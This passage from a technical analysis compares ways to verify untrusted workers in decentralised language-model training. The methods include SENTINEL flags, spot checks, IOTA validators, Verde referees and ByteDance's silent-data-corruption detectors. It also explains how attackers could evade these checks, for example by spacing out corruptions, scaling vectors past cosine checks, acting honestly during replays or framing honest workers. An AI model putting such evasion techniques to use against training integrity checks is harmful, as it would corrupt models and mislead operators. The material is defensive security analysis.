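The row for duplicated work looks calculated rather than measured, because the paper introduces the comparison with the word "Conceptually" and the row's 6,483 tokens per second is exactly half of 12,966. The comparison gives no source for the 12,966 figure. SENTINEL's precision and recall come from an experiment, since they match the paper's main results for this text collection. They are consistent with verifiers that caught 34 of 39 attackers and accused three honest workers.

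The 100% scores also depend on who repeats the work. If both workers in a pair come from a pool in which 37.5% are malicious, 61% of pairs contain at least one attacker. When two workers disagree, the operator knows that one is wrong but not which. In 14% of pairs, both are malicious and could return the same false answer.

Recomputation would have halved the training speed and barely improved the model in this experiment. The final validation loss was 3.784 with SENTINEL and 3.778 in a run without attacks. The stronger reasons for recomputation are that three honest workers were removed and that SENTINEL can't detect some attacks.

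### Random spot checks

An operator can save computation by rechecking only a random share *r* of the messages. One corrupted message escapes detection with probability 1 − *r*, and *n* of them all escape with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ. An attacker sends 1/*r* corrupted messages on average, including the first one caught. These formulas hold only if a check always recognises a corrupted message.

| Share rechecked | One corrupted message escapes | Average number sent until caught | Number for a 95% chance of catching |
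|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 100 | 299 |
| 5% | 95% | 20 | 59 |
| 10% | 90% | 10 | 29 |
| 25% | 75% | 4 | 11 |

Dolatabadi and colleagues object that random checks fail because some attacks can damage training within a few iterations. This is a serious problem on their fixed mesh, where each worker sends one activation per step. At a 5% checking rate, catching an attacker would take 20 steps on average, and its unchecked messages would enter training in the meantime. SENTINEL also often took about six steps to ban an attacker, but it started replacing the affected activation gradients at the first flag.

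The objection is weaker for their distributed run, where each worker handled about 16 mini-batches per step. If a worker corrupted all of them, a 5% check would catch it in just over one step. The operator could also keep a recent copy of the weights and restore it after catching an attacker.

Spot checks work better than SENTINEL's flag counter against patient attackers. The counter removes a flag after 100 clean steps, so a worker that sends a moderately corrupted signal every 101 steps never reaches five flags. Spacing out the attacks doesn't help against random checks, because the attacker is still caught after an average of 1/*r* corrupted messages. A mismatch well outside the rounding tolerance also justifies banning a worker immediately, but a banned attacker could return under a new identity.

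The checker needs a graphics card and the stage's weights, which SENTINEL's verifiers don't have. But Dolatabadi and colleagues recommend keeping at least one trusted worker at every stage so that training can continue if volunteers leave, and that worker could also do the checks. With one trusted worker and seven volunteers at a stage, rechecking 5% of the volunteers' work would take 35% of the trusted worker's time. The stage would lose about 4% of its capacity, compared with 50% for full duplication.

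### Following one worker at a time

Quinque and colleagues chose a different random check for IOTA. A validator picks a worker at random, copies its weights when the replicas synchronise, and repeats its forward and backward passes until the next full synchronisation. Because the validator processes the same inputs, its weights stay very close to the worker's, which solves the problem of drifting replicas. Workers don't know when a validator is checking them, and they earn rewards for the backward passes they complete successfully.

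Catching an attacker takes longer when validators follow individual workers than when the same number of checks are scattered. If four validators watch 128 workers, they repeat about 3% of the work. With scattered checks, an attacker would send an average of 32 corrupted messages before a check caught it. With validators that follow workers, it would last an average of 32 periods between synchronisations and could corrupt every message in all but the last. Quinque and colleagues shorten these periods as far as they can in the first version so that validators can cover more workers.

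IOTA's validators compare results by cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two vectors. Small rounding errors barely change the angle, but scaling a vector up doesn't change it at all, so a worker could multiply its activation by a million and still get a perfect score unless the validator also compares lengths. Quinque and colleagues call their results preliminary and don't report how often validators caught attackers.

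### Rechecking after a flag

The operator could also use SENTINEL's flags to decide what to recheck. In the earlier example of a delayed flag, a malicious worker at stage 5 introduced a small error that first triggered a flag at stage 9. A checker could recompute stage 9 from its recorded input, find that the result matches the recorded output, and clear the honest worker. It would then work back through stages 8, 7 and 6 to stage 5, where the two outputs would differ. This would identify the malicious worker in five stage computations, provided the rounding tolerance is below the original error of 0.01.

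When attackers are rare, false alarms would cause most of the extra computation. If each honest signal has a 1% chance of being flagged and the checker works back to stage 1 each time, a 16-stage pipeline needs about 1.4 extra stage computations per mini-batch in the forward pass, or 8.5% more forward work. Attackers that never cause a flag would still escape, so the operator would also need some random checks.

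### How a referee settles a dispute

A checker with little computing power can find out which of two powerful machines is wrong. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do this for machine learning. A client gives the same training job to at least two providers. If their results differ, a referee looks for the first point where the computations diverged and recomputes only that part. The client gets the correct result as long as one provider is honest, even if most are not.

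The referee first finds the training step. During training, each provider saves checkpoints (copies of the weights and optimiser state) and sends the referee their hashes. Suppose the job has 8,000 steps and each provider saves 20 evenly spaced checkpoints.

1. The referee finds the first checkpoint on which the providers disagree, which narrows the dispute to 400 steps.
2. The providers repeat those 400 steps with 20 new checkpoints, which narrows it to 20 steps.
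3. They repeat the 20 steps and save a checkpoint after each one, which leaves a single step.

With 20 checkpoints per round, the providers repeat less than 6% of the training. With 100, they repeat about 1%, but storage for an 8-billion-parameter model grows from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes. Checkpointing every step from the start would be slow, because hashing the state of such a model took about 15 seconds on an ordinary processor.

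The referee then narrows the dispute to one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. The providers list every operation in the step in a fixed order, with hashes of its inputs and outputs. The referee checks that each list agrees with the hashes the provider has already submitted, which stops a provider from changing its story. It then finds the first entry that differs and asks what the difference is:

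- If the providers disagree about which operation comes next, the referee compares their lists with the model the client specified.
- If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it back to the starting checkpoint or to an earlier operation on which they agreed.
- If they agree on the inputs but not the output, the referee runs that one operation.

The rest of the list may differ too, because later operations in the dishonest provider's run received a wrong input. The referee ignores these differences, just as recomputing a contaminated worker's output from the input it received clears that worker. Arun and colleagues estimate that running one operation takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

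### Making the arithmetic repeatable

If one digit in a billion differs, the whole hash changes, so honest providers must get exactly the same results on different hardware for their hashes to match. RepOps, a library by Arun and colleagues, fixes the order of additions. In a matrix multiplication, the graphics card can still calculate many entries of the result at once, but it adds the terms of each entry one after another in a set order.

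This makes training slower. The table shows the extra time compared with PyTorch's standard operations, all in 32-bit arithmetic.

| Model and task | Graphics card | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, training | T4 | 258% |
| DistilBERT, training | A100, 40 GB | 312% |
| Llama 1B, training | T4 | 374% |
| Llama 1B, training | A100, 40 GB | 67% |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuning | A100, 80 GB | 126% |

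Arun and colleagues also discuss an alternative method by Srivastava and colleagues, which calculates at higher precision, rounds the results and records the doubtful rounding decisions for the checker. The method adds only 20–40% to the training time of GPT-2, but it needs 18 MB of records per training step for the 1.5-billion-parameter version and can fail if an error spreads beyond the extra digits.

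Verde does not yet cover pipelines. RepOps guarantees identical results only when each provider uses a single graphics card, and Arun and colleagues leave pipeline parallelism to future work. In principle, an operator could give two pipes the same mini-batch and treat each pipe as a provider. The first operation on which they differ would belong to a particular stage and therefore a particular worker. By the time the referee found it, the other replicas might already have averaged the corrupted gradient into their weights, so the operator would also need a way to undo the update.

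The next table compares each method's total computation with that of training without checks. The figures for SENTINEL, duplication and spot checks don't include sending and storing data.

| Method | Total computation | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| SENTINEL | About 1 times | No repeated work |
| Spot checks of 5% | 1.05 times | Calculation |
| Full duplication | 2 times | Calculation |
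| Verde, two providers, Llama 1B on an A100 | 3.3 times | Twice the measured RepOps time |
| Cryptographic proof | At least 10,000 times | Estimate by Arun and colleagues |

A cryptographic proof lets a provider show that it did the work correctly without anyone repeating it. For a network of 125 million parameters, proving one training step takes about 15 minutes.

### Predicting the output instead of recomputing it

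Statisticians have a cheaper way to take the input into account. Budhathoki, Minorics and colleagues (2022), in *Causal structure-based root cause analysis of outliers*, measure how much each variable in a network of causes contributed to an outlier. Their method needs a map of which variables affect which, and a model of how they do so. The 2019 version of the work, by Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues, sets out the central idea, a conditional outlier score. In its simplest form this is

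score = |observed value − value expected from the inputs| / usual size of the prediction error

Janzing and colleagues tested conditional scores on rivers in England. They used the flow at three stations to predict the flow at a fourth, just below where the rivers meet. On 16 March 2019, the fourth station scored 9.58 against its own history, but its conditional score was only 2.39 because the rivers above it were also high. In simulations with 190 random networks, conditional scores were also consistently better at finding the variables the researchers had disturbed.

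*Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) criticises such methods for showing where an anomaly starts but not how it arises. An operator deciding which worker to ban mainly needs to know where the anomaly starts.

Recomputing the output with the stage's own weights gives the most accurate version of this score, because the usual prediction error is just rounding. A learned version would instead use a small model to approximate the stage's output. For the 1,024-number activations in the main SENTINEL experiments, a linear regression would need about a million weights, while the stages of the full model average nearly 40 million each. The regression would have to be refitted as the stage's weights changed, and if it treated each token separately, it would miss the information that attention moves between tokens.

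Residual connections allow an even simpler test: the verifier subtracts the input from the output and checks only what the stage added. Suppose the input is normally 10 and the stage normally adds 1. If an attacker at an earlier stage raises the input to 14, an honest worker might add 1.2 and send 15.2. Its output is 4.2 too high, but the part it added is only 0.2 too high. A malicious worker that receives 10 and sends 15.2 has added 5.2, far more than the normal 1.

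This test would fail for some attacks. If an attacker at an earlier stage sends all zeros, an honest Llama 3 stage adds nothing and sends zeros too, so it looks like a worker that skipped its computation. A regression fitted to clean inputs could fail in the same way, because corrupted inputs may be unlike its training data. Janzing and colleagues ran their tests on rivers and simulated networks, where relationships are much simpler than in a transformer stage. Using a learned predictor to choose which workers to recheck would be safer than using it to decide which to ban.

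Some root-cause methods make no predictions and instead compare how unusual each variable is on its own. Orchard, Okati and colleagues (2025), in *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge*, prove that a weak anomaly is unlikely to cause a stronger one in certain networks, including simple chains like a pipeline. That would point to the most abnormal worker, or one before it, as the source. However, an attacker can make the unlikely case happen by looking for the rare small error that later stages will enlarge. Janzing and colleagues' earlier version of the result averages over outliers that arise naturally, not ones an attacker has chosen.

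## What hardware faults in data centres show about finding the source

Data-centre operators have to trace wrong numbers to their source even when there is no attacker. A worn or defective chip sometimes returns a wrong result without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Other machines then use the wrong number as if it were correct, just as they would if an attacker had sent it.

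These faults are rare on any one chip but common in a large training run. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, report 18 incidents on 13 faulty graphics cards over 35 million card-hours at ByteDance. At that rate, a job using 10,000 cards would have an incident about every eight days. Only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible training failure.

Testing cards before they enter service doesn't catch every fault. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 faulty cards from ByteDance's clusters. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in those early tests, and 40% appeared about a year after the cards entered service. Some of the confirmed faulty cards got a computation wrong every time engineers replayed it, while others got it wrong only about once in 100 million replays.

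### Stopping errors from spreading in order to measure them

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) measured errors where they start. They paired each of 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests with a healthy one and trained the same model on both. Their software settings made healthy machines produce identical results, so any difference had to come from a fault.

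After each attention or feed-forward computation, they compared the two machines' outputs and overwrote the faulty machine's output with the healthy machine's, so the next computation started from a correct input. They did the same in the backward pass.

Most machines made few errors, but some errors were very large. The machine with the most errors got 2.9% of the numbers in its forward attention outputs wrong, while three of the 15 machines made no errors in this test. On another machine, the errors in the attention output averaged 1,120 times the correct values in the worst case.

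In a second experiment, Ma and colleagues let errors spread within a training step, then copied the healthy machine's weights to the faulty one. The error in the parameter gradients never exceeded 5.1% of the correct gradient's length.

In a third experiment, Ma and colleagues stopped correcting the faulty machines. During pretraining, the loss stayed almost identical to that of the healthy machines, but the weights drifted apart. They drifted at similar rates on most machines, even though some made far more errors than others. Ma and colleagues think the drift depends more on the shape of the loss surface than on the faults. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, another study of real faulty hardware, also links the damage to how stable the training is. The damage to a model is therefore poor evidence of how bad the original fault was.

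The corrections affected the measurements by slowing the machines down, which made faults rarer. One machine seldom made errors when the researchers corrected every computation, but it had wrong gradients at every step in the second experiment. Each model ran on a single machine, so the study didn't measure errors passing between pipeline stages.

### Detecting a fault without identifying the machine

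Xia and colleagues' fault injections showed which errors fade inside a transformer layer, and they used those results to design a defence called TrainSDC. They tested it on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. Six graphics cards each held a full copy of the model, so there was no pipeline. In each run, they injected 813 faults into the outputs of individual components or the gradients coming back to them. Each fault corrupted 10, 1,000 or 100,000 numbers by flipping four bits in each.

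TrainSDC has two checks for the forward pass:

- It calculates attention's queries and keys twice from the same input and weights, then compares short fingerprints of the results. Errors here are hard to see later, so it checks them directly.
- For other errors, a "residual gain guard" divides the size of the activation after an attention or feed-forward part by its size before. It compares this ratio with the median for the other replicas, and raises an alarm if one replica stands out much more than usual. It monitors four layers of each model.

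The table shows the share of forward faults that triggered an alarm.

| Numbers corrupted | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 69% |
| 100,000 | 86% | 78% |
| All faults | 71% | 63% |

TrainSDC caught every fault in the queries and keys. Of the faults it missed, 29% were in the attention scores or the attention weights calculated from them.

In 1,628 steps without injected faults, TrainSDC raised one false alarm. This rate is comparable to *a* in the earlier formula, the share of honest signals flagged when inputs are clean. A run without faults has no contaminated workers, so it can't measure *b*, the share of honest signals flagged when inputs are corrupted.

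These results cover only detection. The guard labels the replica with the largest deviation the "faulty candidate", but Xia and colleagues don't report how often it was the right one. TrainSDC doesn't need to identify the faulty replica, because after any alarm all the replicas discard their gradients and repeat the step. The final loss stayed within 0.001 of a fault-free run when TrainSDC combined this response with a rescaling of gradients that made bit flips less harmful. The protection added 1.65% to the training time for Llama and 6.76% for Qwen.

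In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) also repeat the latest training step when a weight update looks harmful. Their detector uses the size of the weight updates and of the whole model's gradient, so it doesn't show which machine caused the problem.

An operator who used the gain guard to assign blame in a pipeline could accuse honest workers. Suppose a layer normally receives an activation of size 10 and adds 1 in the same direction, so the ratio of output to input is 1.1. If an attacker at an earlier stage raises the activation to 100, normalisation keeps the layer's own contribution at 1. The ratio falls to 1.01, so the honest layer looks abnormal. In Xia and colleagues' tests, a difference this large would have exceeded the minimum thresholds at every monitored layer except the first. Comparing the output's size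 with the input's is better than looking at the output alone, but it doesn't show whether the layer computed correctly.

Repeating a step also works only if the fault doesn't return. Xia and colleagues assumed that faults were temporary and switched off fault injection during the repeat. At ByteDance, Lei and colleagues found that every incident they detected came from a card that later produced errors again. An operator with such a card has to find and remove it.

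### Removing the whole pipeline

ByteDance's fault-handling system, ByteRobust, often removes a group of machines without identifying the faulty one. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* illustrates this with a stall in a job on 16 machines, numbered 0 to 15. Machine 15 held the last stage of a pipeline and got stuck during the backward pass. Machines 12 to 14, which held the earlier stages, then got stuck trying to exchange gradients. The other 12 machines finished their backward passes and began averaging their parameter gradients.

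A stall sends no wrong numbers, but it creates the same problem of attribution, because healthy machines downstream stop working normally. ByteRobust handles it in three steps:

1. It collects stack traces, which list the functions each program is in the middle of running.
2. It sorts matching traces into groups, treats the largest groups as healthy and marks the rest as outliers.
3. It looks for a set of machines that the outliers share, such as a pipeline, and removes the whole set.

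In the example, the outliers were machines 12 to 15, so ByteRobust removed all four and restarted training with replacements. In a real case, it removed a pipeline of six machines. Several days of testing later showed that two had defective processor cores and that the other four had been removed unnecessarily.

On a job with 9,600 graphics cards, each pipeline had about eight machines, of which one or two were typically faulty. If one was faulty, removing the pipeline also removed seven healthy machines, giving a precision of 12.5%. The false-positive rate was only 0.6%, because the job was large enough to have 1,199 healthy machines.

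This trade-off works well for ByteDance, which owns the machines. Its engineers once spent more than an hour and a half diagnosing a stall by hand. If 9,600 cards sat idle for an hour and a half, they would lose 14,400 hours of computing time. The 56 cards in seven healthy machines could sit idle for ten days without losing that much. ByteDance can also test the removed machines and put the healthy ones back to work.

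The same policy would be unfair to paid or volunteer participants. The operator could restart quickly, but honest participants would lose their place in the run and any income from it, such as IOTA's rewards. They might also be unable to prove that their machines worked correctly.

Group removal would also let a few attackers exclude many honest workers. On the main SENTINEL grid, eight attackers, one in each pipe, could get all 128 workers removed. A fairer operator could pause a suspicious pipe, keep paying its members and recompute their recorded work before banning anyone.

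### Finding the faulty card

Zheng and colleagues' system, SDCHunter, also removes a group first, but then finds the individual card. When training behaves strangely, it reloads a recent checkpoint, gives two sets of pipelines the same data, and compares hashes of the signals at the boundaries between stages. If there is no majority among the hashes, it adds a third set of pipelines on spare machines. It then removes the pipeline whose hashes differ from the others and lets training resume.

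SDCHunter then replays the problem on the suspicious pipeline and a healthy one, and compares the results layer by layer. It identifies the card that produced the first differing result as faulty. As with Verde's referee, later differences don't count against other cards. In tests with injected faults, SDCHunter detected 91% of the faulty cards and identified the right card each time. Monitoring the loss detected 16% and never identified the card.

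Zheng and colleagues also report that SDCHunter covered 100% of the confirmed faulty cards in production. This is weaker evidence than the injection tests because the confirmed cards may be the ones SDCHunter itself had found, in which case it could hardly have scored below 100%. It had found 40 cards, and the percentages for competing methods are all multiples of 2.5%, which fits a sample of 40.

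ByteDance fixed the order of operations so that results could be compared exactly. This changed the time per training step by less than 0.01%, far less than RepOps added. Much of the difference is probably because RepOps has to work across different types of graphics card. Volunteers bring different cards, so the slowdown when training on their machines would be closer to that of RepOps.

Lei and colleagues' system, AEGIS, checks computations as they happen, so it doesn't have to compare whole pipelines. It uses a shortcut to check matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a transformer's work. Suppose a card multiplies the input (1, 2) by a matrix with rows (3, 4) and (5, 6). The output is (13, 16), which adds up to 29. The card can get the same total by adding up each row, which gives 7 and 11, and then calculating 1 × 7 + 2 × 11.

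| Card | Input | Output | Sum of output | Sum by shortcut | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, clean input | (1, 2) | (13, 16) | 29 | 29 | Match |
| Healthy, corrupted input | (1, 3) | (18, 22) | 40 | 40 | Match |
| Faulty, clean input | (1, 2) | (13, 17) | 30 | 29 | Mismatch |

The check clears the healthy card with a corrupted input, as full recomputation would, but needs far less arithmetic.

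Ma and colleagues had tried a check of this kind and found it unreliable. Lei and colleagues explain that rounding to 16 bits creates mismatches of its own, which can hide a real fault. AEGIS therefore adds up the output in 32-bit form, before the card rounds it. If the totals still differ too much, AEGIS repeats part of the computation while the card is idle and reports a fault only if the results differ.

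A second check in AEGIS found 12 of the 18 incidents. Many training systems, including Agora, save memory by recomputing activations in the backward pass. AEGIS compares fingerprints of the original and recomputed activations. Volunteers could use the same check to find faults in their own cards. In production, AEGIS slowed training by 0.86%.

AEGIS also issues a warning when one replica's checksum mismatch is far larger than the other replicas'. Of 21 warnings, 11 came from cards with reproducible faults and six from one card with a suspected fault that engineers couldn't reproduce. Three more came from different cards early in training, when unusual values are common, and were probably false alarms. AEGIS keeps these warnings separate from confirmed faults, whereas SENTINEL bans workers based on similar comparisons.

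### What an attacker can choose

Unlike a faulty chip, an attacker can choose the size of the errors, and could aim for the small ones that TrainSDC missed more than half the time. The overall recall of 71% or 63% depends on the mix of faults that Xia and colleagues injected, so it doesn't predict how many deliberate errors TrainSDC would catch.

SDCHunter can find a faulty card because the card may repeat its error when engineers replay the same work, but an attacker can behave honestly during the replay. AEGIS has a related weakness. It runs its checks on the machine that did the work, so a malicious participant could alter the software to report that everything matched.

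ByteDance's engineers found that each incident of silent corruption typically involved one machine, and SDCHunter relies on faults being rare and independent. Attackers can place themselves in several pipes and send the same false values, so that the honest pipe looks faulty because its values differ. Unlike hardware faults, which have no intended target, attackers can also choose errors that make a particular honest worker look guilty.

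Accidental faults will still occur among honest volunteers. If each of the 330 contributor nodes in Pluralis-8B had run one card for all 40 days, ByteDance's rate would imply about 0.16 incidents. The true rate could be higher, because volunteers' cards may not go through a data centre's tests. Recomputation would identify a faulty card as the source of an error, but it wouldn't show whether the owner was dishonest. A permanent ban after one mismatch could therefore punish an honest volunteer whose card was faulty.
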